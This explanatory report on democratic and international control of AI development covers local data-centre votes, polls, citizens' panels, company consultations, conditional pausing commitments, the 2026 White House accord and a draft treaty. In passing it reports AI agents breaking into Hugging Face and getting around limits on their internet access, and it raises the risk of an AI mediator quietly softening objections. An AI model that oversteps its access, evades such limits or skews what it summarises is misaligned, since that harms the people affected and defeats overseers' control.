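Limiting data centres is an indirect way to decide about AI. Ohio voters told WVXU that they were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials, which are good reasons to refuse a large building whatever its computers do. A cap on megawatts applies equally to a data centre that trains a frontier model and one that streams films. A company that Trenton refuses can build in another state or abroad, and the resulting model will still affect people in Trenton. The votes also do nothing about models already trained, and National Law Review suggests that they make existing data centres more valuable by limiting new competition.

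If enough places refused data centres, computing power could become scarce enough to slow AI development. But like the purchases of Kahn's hundred consumers, this would be the combined result of separate decisions. Each town decided about its own land, and nobody asked Americans as a whole how much computing power to devote to AI. A statewide vote would come a little closer to that question. The campaign group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for an amendment to the state constitution that would prohibit large data centres.

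These votes can also be hard for officials to reverse. Governing quotes a campaigner in California's San Gabriel Valley who welcomed an earlier ban because future city councils could not overturn it. A later public vote can still overturn a ban, which is how Graubünden eventually admitted cars.

### Elections and opinion polls

Elections bind more people than any local measure, but voters only choose who holds office, and the winners decide the policy. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the same question as being about AI *and* data centres. The difference matters because a voter angry about an electricity bill could call data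 centres crucial without having a view on AI.

Voters do seem to connect AI with data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), based on interviews with thousands of voters, found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. But the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters, so a vote for a candidate who opposed data centres may have had little to do with that issue.

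Surveys can ask about AI separately. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 and asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

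An ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published the following month found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society. A third saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction. Half said AI was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These answers do not contradict each other, because people can use a product and still wish that society had less of it.

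These answers show dissatisfaction but are a poor guide to what people would choose. Someone who says AI is developing too fast might want a permanent ban, a month of extra testing or a tax. Respondents did not have to weigh a slower pace against losing a useful medicine or falling behind China. Voters also had no obvious way to act on their dissatisfaction, since 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A truck driver interviewed in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) expected AI to threaten his job but thought he could do nothing to control it.

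So far the election has affected who will write any AI law more than what the law will contain. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have formed a cross-party caucus on AI safety. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

### Lay people who study the question

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. Its members can spend days on a question that most voters consider for a few minutes. In the 1970s and 1980s, an American city and the Danish parliament tried something similar for questions about new technologies, though neither chose participants purely by lot.

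In 1976, the year after Asilomar, Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, where eminent scientists disagreed about the danger. The city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which it later extended. It also had the city manager appoint eight residents to a review board. They included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a businessman, but nobody who worked on recombinant DNA. They met for roughly 100 hours over about four months, visited laboratories and had scientists from the two sides question each other in a mock court.

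In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH's rules, with extra safeguards. The council turned this advice into law in February. The law banned experiments in the highest risk class, set up a local biohazards committee and applied to every laboratory in the city, whether or not the NIH funded its work. The board delayed some research by about seven months and tightened the conditions for it, but did not stop it. It also gave the universities the city's permission, which they had not had before.

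The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament set up to advise it, held its first consensus conference in 1987. At these conferences, about fifteen lay people prepared over two weekends and decided which questions to ask and which experts to hear. They then questioned the experts in public for several days and wrote a report. The experts could correct factual mistakes in the report but not change its conclusions. The organisers chose the panel from volunteers to get a mixture of ages, occupations and regions.

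After the 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament left the genetic engineering of animals out of a national research programme. After a 1989 conference on treating food with radiation, parliament allowed the practice only for dried spices. Both decisions matched the panels' advice, although members of parliament might have reached them anyway. The advice was easier to act on because it reached people who controlled the relevant law or money. The Danish state stopped funding the board at the end of 2011, and a non-profit foundation took over its work.

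### Consultations by AI companies

AI companies have asked the public for advice mainly about how a chatbot should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population, to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, selected statements with support across groups of voters, and turned them into principles.

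Only about half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public's put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained one research model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one clause from the exercise to train a model it deployed.

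In 2023 OpenAI instead held a competition, giving $100,000 each to ten teams to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. Their designs included video discussions in small groups and a process for turning people's judgements about particular cases into general rules. One team, led by Andrew Konya, asked Americans to write guidelines for how a chatbot should handle medical advice, information about vaccines, and wars. The resulting guidelines were supported by 75% to 81% of participants, and by at least 70% of every demographic group the team examined. OpenAI said it would build on the experiments, but had not promised to adopt any team's rules.

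Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll for Meta in October 2023, with about 1,500 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers suggests what the wider public might think if it had time to consider the subject. In Meta's poll, majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, provided users know this. A second forum in 2024 covered AI agents, with participants from countries including India, Nigeria and Turkey.

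The participants in these exercises helped write rules for products that the companies already intended to sell. None of the exercises let the public decide whether a company should deploy a model. In Winner's terms, the participants were helping to introduce a technology they had no opportunity to refuse.

### How much power the public received

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for measuring how far an authority, such as a company or a ministry, has handed over a decision:

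- **Level 0:** the authority decides alone.
- **Level 1:** the public gives advice, when the authority wants it and on a question the authority chooses.
- **Level 2:** the public produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority vetoes or changes it by a procedure fixed beforehand.
- **Level 3:** the public's decision is binding.
- **Level 4:** a binding process starts automatically when a set condition is met.
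- **Level 5:** the public also controls when and how such processes take place.

They place Meta's forums at level 1 and say Collective Constitutional AI was arguably there too. The other grades in the table follow from their definitions.

| Process | What the public considered | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian referendum | Whether to start a power station | 3 |
| Local measures begun by petition | What companies may build in a town | 4 |
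| Cambridge review board | Whether and how to allow an experiment | 1 |
| Danish consensus conferences | Policy on a technology | 1 |
| Collective Constitutional AI | A chatbot's principles | Arguably 1 |
| OpenAI's grants | Ways to set rules for AI | At most 1 |
| Meta's forums | A chatbot's behaviour | 1 |

Local measures begun by petition reach level 4 because enough signatures force a vote even if officials oppose it. Mother Jones reports that citizens started more than half of the data-centre measures. The scale fits Cambridge less well, because voters could remove the councillors who received the board's advice, whereas Anthropic's users cannot remove its executives.

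A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an authority to the verdict of an uninformed or unrepresentative group can produce a bad decision that nobody can correct. For example, Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual social media posts (level 4), but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

Under companies' own procedures for releasing frontier models, the public has stayed at level 0. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision affects outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. This resembles the all-affected principle. Their examples include the safety standards a model must meet before release. At level 2, a company could promise to follow standards set by a representative panel unless it published a reason from an agreed list. At level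 4, the panel would meet whenever a new model passed a certain capability threshold.

### Lack of expertise and lack of time

Few members of the public could tell whether an AI model's safeguards against cyberattacks are adequate. The Cambridge board could not judge at first whether bacteria would escape from a laboratory, but its members learned enough to ask for specific precautions. As in the Florida Keys, knowing the biology was not enough to decide how much risk to accept. Consulting only experts would not have ended the dispute, because they disagreed.

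A lay panel on AI would have more trouble getting independent evidence than the Cambridge board did. The board could call well-informed critics from the same universities that wanted the laboratory. Much of the evidence about a new AI model is held by its developer, and in 2026 the US government kept its own review procedure secret. The panel would need independent testers and, to see classified results, a few members with security clearance. A referendum would be worse suited to such evidence, because most voters have little reason to spend weeks studying a question when their single vote will almost certainly not change the result.

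A seven-month public review would be long for a company that launches several models a year, but Konya's team reported that it could run its whole process in two weeks, with more than 1,500 participants, for around $10,000. An organiser could choose and brief a standing panel in advance, then call it when a developer finished a model. That would fit within the 30 days that the US government already allows itself to review a covered model. However, a hurried panel depends more heavily on whoever writes its briefing. The public could avoid much of this time pressure by settling the standards beforehand and leaving officials to apply them to each model.

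Ovadya and colleagues argue that better processes need not be slow, in response to the fear that democratic countries would fall behind others. Their argument applies to the time a panel takes to decide, but not to any delay the panel then orders.

### Who sets the question, and who can ignore the answer

Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power shows how much the choice of options matters. All three proposals on the ballot would eventually phase out nuclear power, so nobody could vote to keep it permanently. The second proposal received the most votes, with 39.1%, and the third, which called for a faster phase-out, received 38.7%. The vote was advisory. Parliament set a 2010 deadline for the phase-out but later abandoned it, and Sweden still runs reactors.

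A company that consults the public can steer the result in the same way. If it asks how a chatbot should behave, it will learn little about whether people want the chatbot. The Danish panels had more freedom because they could write their own questions, though the board still chose the subject. A fair consultation about deployment would need to offer "do not release it" and "wait" as options, and a sponsor with money at stake should not write the question alone.

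Letting citizens start the process, as many American towns do, gives them more control but does not remove the influence of money. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in saying so, but if it is roughly right, the companies' spending did not win them these votes. Spending might have more effect on questions people feel less strongly about than their electricity bills.

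Advice can be useless if the sponsor can quietly drop it. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on "without a filter" the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate, whose 150 members were drawn by lot. He later rejected three of its 149 proposals, and his government weakened others. The convention had published its proposals, so everyone could see what happened to them. A company should likewise have to publish the advice it receives and answer each point. This costs little and makes it harder to use a consultation as advertising.

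Binding a company is harder. Anthropic rewrote its own scaling policy in February 2026, and it could withdraw a promise to obey a public panel just as easily. A contract, a change to the company's charter or a law would bind it more firmly. An elected legislature could also follow a citizens' assembly with a binding vote, as Ireland did when an assembly's recommendations on abortion led to a referendum in 2018.

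### AI as a mediator

AI can reduce the work of deliberation by summarising thousands of comments, translating between languages or proposing wording that different groups might accept. In experiments that Google DeepMind published in 2024, more than 5,000 people in Britain discussed political questions in small groups. A language model drafted a joint statement from each group's opinions and revised it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved somewhat closer together. The researchers found that the successful statements took account of dissenting views. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the model would outperform skilled mediators.

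An AI mediator helps most when a group is too large for everyone to read what the others have written. It does not help people obtain evidence that a company keeps secret, or make the company follow their conclusions. If the group is deciding whether to allow a new model, using a mediator from the same developer creates a conflict of interest. A mediator that consistently softened objections could change the result without any participant noticing. Organisers can reduce this risk by using a different developer's model, publishing the original comments beside the summaries and letting participants reject the draft.

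## Agreements among rival companies and states

A public panel could persuade one company to hold back a model, but the company's rivals could still release theirs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, had the same weakness. In it, the company promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such promises if-then commitments. The "if" concerned only Anthropic's own model, so the company would have had to pause even while a less careful competitor carried on.

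The February 2026 version, described earlier, removed that risk by making a pause depend on a significant lead over competitors. This makes sense for a company that thinks its rivals are more reckless. But if two companies are level and both follow the new rule, neither will pause, even if both think the danger is too great and each would stop if the other did. To avoid this, each would have to make its promise depend on what the other does.

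### "I will if you will"

In a conditional commitment, an actor promises to hold back if enough others do the same. The promise must specify the event that starts the pause (the trigger), such as a model failing a safety test, and how many rivals, or which ones, must join before the promise takes effect (the threshold). The participants also need a way to check on each other and a penalty for anyone who breaks the agreement.

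*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which AI developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and the other developers pause related work once they learn of the failure. The developers then study the problem and resume only when they have met a safety standard. In the weakest version, only public pressure keeps developers to the scheme. In the stronger versions, they sign an agreement, share an auditor or have a legal duty to pause.

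Setting a minimum number of members before an agreement takes effect protects those who sign early. The Montreal Protocol, for example, took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had joined. Requiring every rival to join lets any one of them block the agreement, but requiring fewer tempts a company to stay outside and overtake the rest.

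The earlier payoff tables showed that a check can be enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma example, accelerating alone gave a payoff of 7 instead of 6, so the expected penalty must be greater than 1. The penalty for a detected breach must therefore exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, or 10 if they catch one in ten, and 10 is the value of winning the race.

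The other side can also punish a breach by racing again. Suppose two companies received those prisoner's-dilemma payoffs every month. A company that cheated would get 7 a month instead of 6 until its rival noticed, and then 5 a month with both racing. If the rival took three months to notice, the cheating company would gain 3 in total and then lose 1 every month, so cheating would benefit it only if the race ended within six months. The threat is therefore weakest near the end of a race, when the models are probably most dangerous.

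### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatures.

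The letter said that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but it did not yet ask anyone to slow down. That made it easy to sign, but it also showed each company that many people at its competitors were worried too, which is useful to know in an assurance game.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

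1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training, but he hoped it could gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the essay's four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

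Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* reports that Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. He was therefore endorsing much less than the second step. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters.

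The companies have made the most progress on the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (The American Conservative) reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

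Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. Embedded evaluators could still provide the check in a conditional commitment, but the companies have not agreed on its other parts.

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to supply some of them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop a more advanced one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

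### Pauses that no rival had to match

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own training in 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

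Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. In November it announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training its next model. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, and now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on the next one's capabilities.

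These pauses show that a leading developer can withstand a delay of some weeks. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of restraint, because it had just lost control of its agents and another break-in would have hurt it too. Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted its delay, and its February policy would probably not have required the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also counts four new Gemini models from Google since mid-October, but they all came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so they do not show how Google will respond.

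Outsiders have had to take most of this on trust. Wiblin wants Congress to question the companies under oath about, among other things, which models they are training now and how much computing power they are using.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* and others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

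ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes an accord with four layers. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team test those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it may one day make sense to write the measures into law.

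The accord commits more companies to outside checks than Amodei's essay did. But no test result would trigger a pause, and nobody promised to slow down. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Cato Institute objects that no agency is assigned to judge whether companies comply, and that the accord sets no threshold for a breach.

An earlier assessment, the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more hopeful. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. It also supports letting companies choose their own auditors, though the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that this would make the audits less honest.

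The accord was still voluntary in early December, when AP reported that Trump continued to favour self-policing. That week several of the same companies signed ten more principles, named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had held a meeting on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as a "human-centred approach" to AI. Repeated meetings may help rivals trust each other, but a new pledge adds little if nobody checks whether the companies kept the previous one.

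### The dialogue with China

Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents to it. The two governments were due to talk again by November. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's escaped AI agents for a deliberate attack, and it might slowly change what each side believes about the danger, but it doesn't limit anyone's AI development. After the November elections, Wiblin still treated an AI treaty with China as something the United States might one day want.

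The New Indian Express discusses a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of its four cases, called Trust, both sides would like to pause but fear that the other will not, as in the assurance game. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard uses the time to catch up. A conditional commitment fails in this case because the laggard does not want to pause. In the model, the laggard stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but having fewer chips does not make it stop.

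The newspaper therefore criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chip controls and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. This is a good point about how to reach an agreement, but chip controls also protect the leader if there is no agreement, and Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve America's bargaining position.

### Competition law

An agreement among rival companies to slow down may be illegal in the United States, even if they all want to prevent a disaster. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as one to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protection for joint research only partly covers such agreements.

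A company that publicly offers to pause if its competitors do might be inviting an unlawful agreement. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a company that printed newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a public call with investors to signal that it would stop a price war if its rival did. A company that pauses alone runs little risk of this kind.

Congress could grant an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one "a ruse", and The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel that keeps new firms out. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop their models could also discuss prices. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would make private deals unnecessary. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*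 likewise suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good.

### What inspectors can count

Governments have tended to ban what they can detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can even measure where the frontier is.

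Evaluators embedded in an American company could observe its work from within, but a rival state would be much less willing to give foreigners an employee's access to its most valuable software. Inspectors could more easily count advanced chips, which few companies make, and check how much computing power a large training run uses.

Like the FRONTIER Act's threshold, a limit on computing power weakens as training becomes more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ a little over two years from now. More countries and companies could then afford to train such a model.

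Countries outside an agreement might catch up before Amodei had his extra year or two. He writes that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States would lose its lead if it slowed by a year and China did not slow at all. The loss might be smaller in practice, because developers who are behind also learn by copying the leader. Mowshowitz thinks China is further behind in its ability to advance the frontier on its own.

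The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is not enough. It wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verification, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. This would give more of the affected people a say, but verification would still depend on the United States and China letting inspectors in.

### A draft treaty

According to the Center for AI Safety, over 50,000 people had signed an open letter against superintelligence by late 2025. The letter called for a ban on building it until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty for a halt, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk,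 and monitor smaller ones. They would also supervise any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. People could keep using existing models.

The draft would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, to address falling costs. This is its most difficult provision, because a few people with a whiteboard can make such discoveries, and a ban would cover useful science. Members could impose sanctions on a state that breaks the rules, or that refuses to join and builds dangerous AI anyway, and could use force as a last resort. MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

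| Arrangement | Trigger for slowing down | Who must take part | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy since February | Inadequate safeguards, if it has a significant lead | Anthropic alone | Mostly its own tests | Loss of reputation |
| Embedded evaluators | None | Each company decides for itself | Outsiders with access | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | None | Six companies signed | Auditors they choose | None stated; possibly FTC action |
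| US–China channel | None | Two governments | None announced | None announced |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Permanent cap on training | Coalition led by the US and China | Chip tracking and inspection | Sanctions, then force |

### Those who reject a slowdown

Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The usual answer is that they seek regulation that would bankrupt other companies, which is the same worry about regulatory capture. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his first essay. The risk of capture and the planned share sale are good reasons to examine the details of his plan, but they do not show that he is wrong about the danger.

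Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears a "distraction" and said AI companies should answer for any damage their agents do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. Liability works well for harms a company can pay for. But a company that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would go bankrupt long before it compensated everyone, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little.

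The ChinaTalk discussion also covers how an eighteen-month pause would set back cures for cancer. This could do great harm to people who are ill now, as delays to drugs have done. Amodei takes this harm seriously, and it is one reason he opposes a full pause. The harm from a slowdown depends on what it covers, since a limit on using models to build their successors might still let medical researchers use existing ones.

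Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, saw it as a way to hold back Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips while asking for its cooperation, so Chinese officials have some reason to see the plan this way.

Other critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay by promoting the ban on superintelligence that he and Bernie Sanders have proposed. AP reports that a new group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development.

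Trump's strongest argument is that "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right, the size of the prize makes an agreement harder to keep. In the earlier assurance game, the shared harm from accelerating was 4. If finishing first were worth 20 instead of 10, a country would gain 4.5 in the race by accelerating, more than the harm. The game would then become a prisoner's dilemma even though the danger is the same, and a promise to slow down would need a penalty for breaking it.
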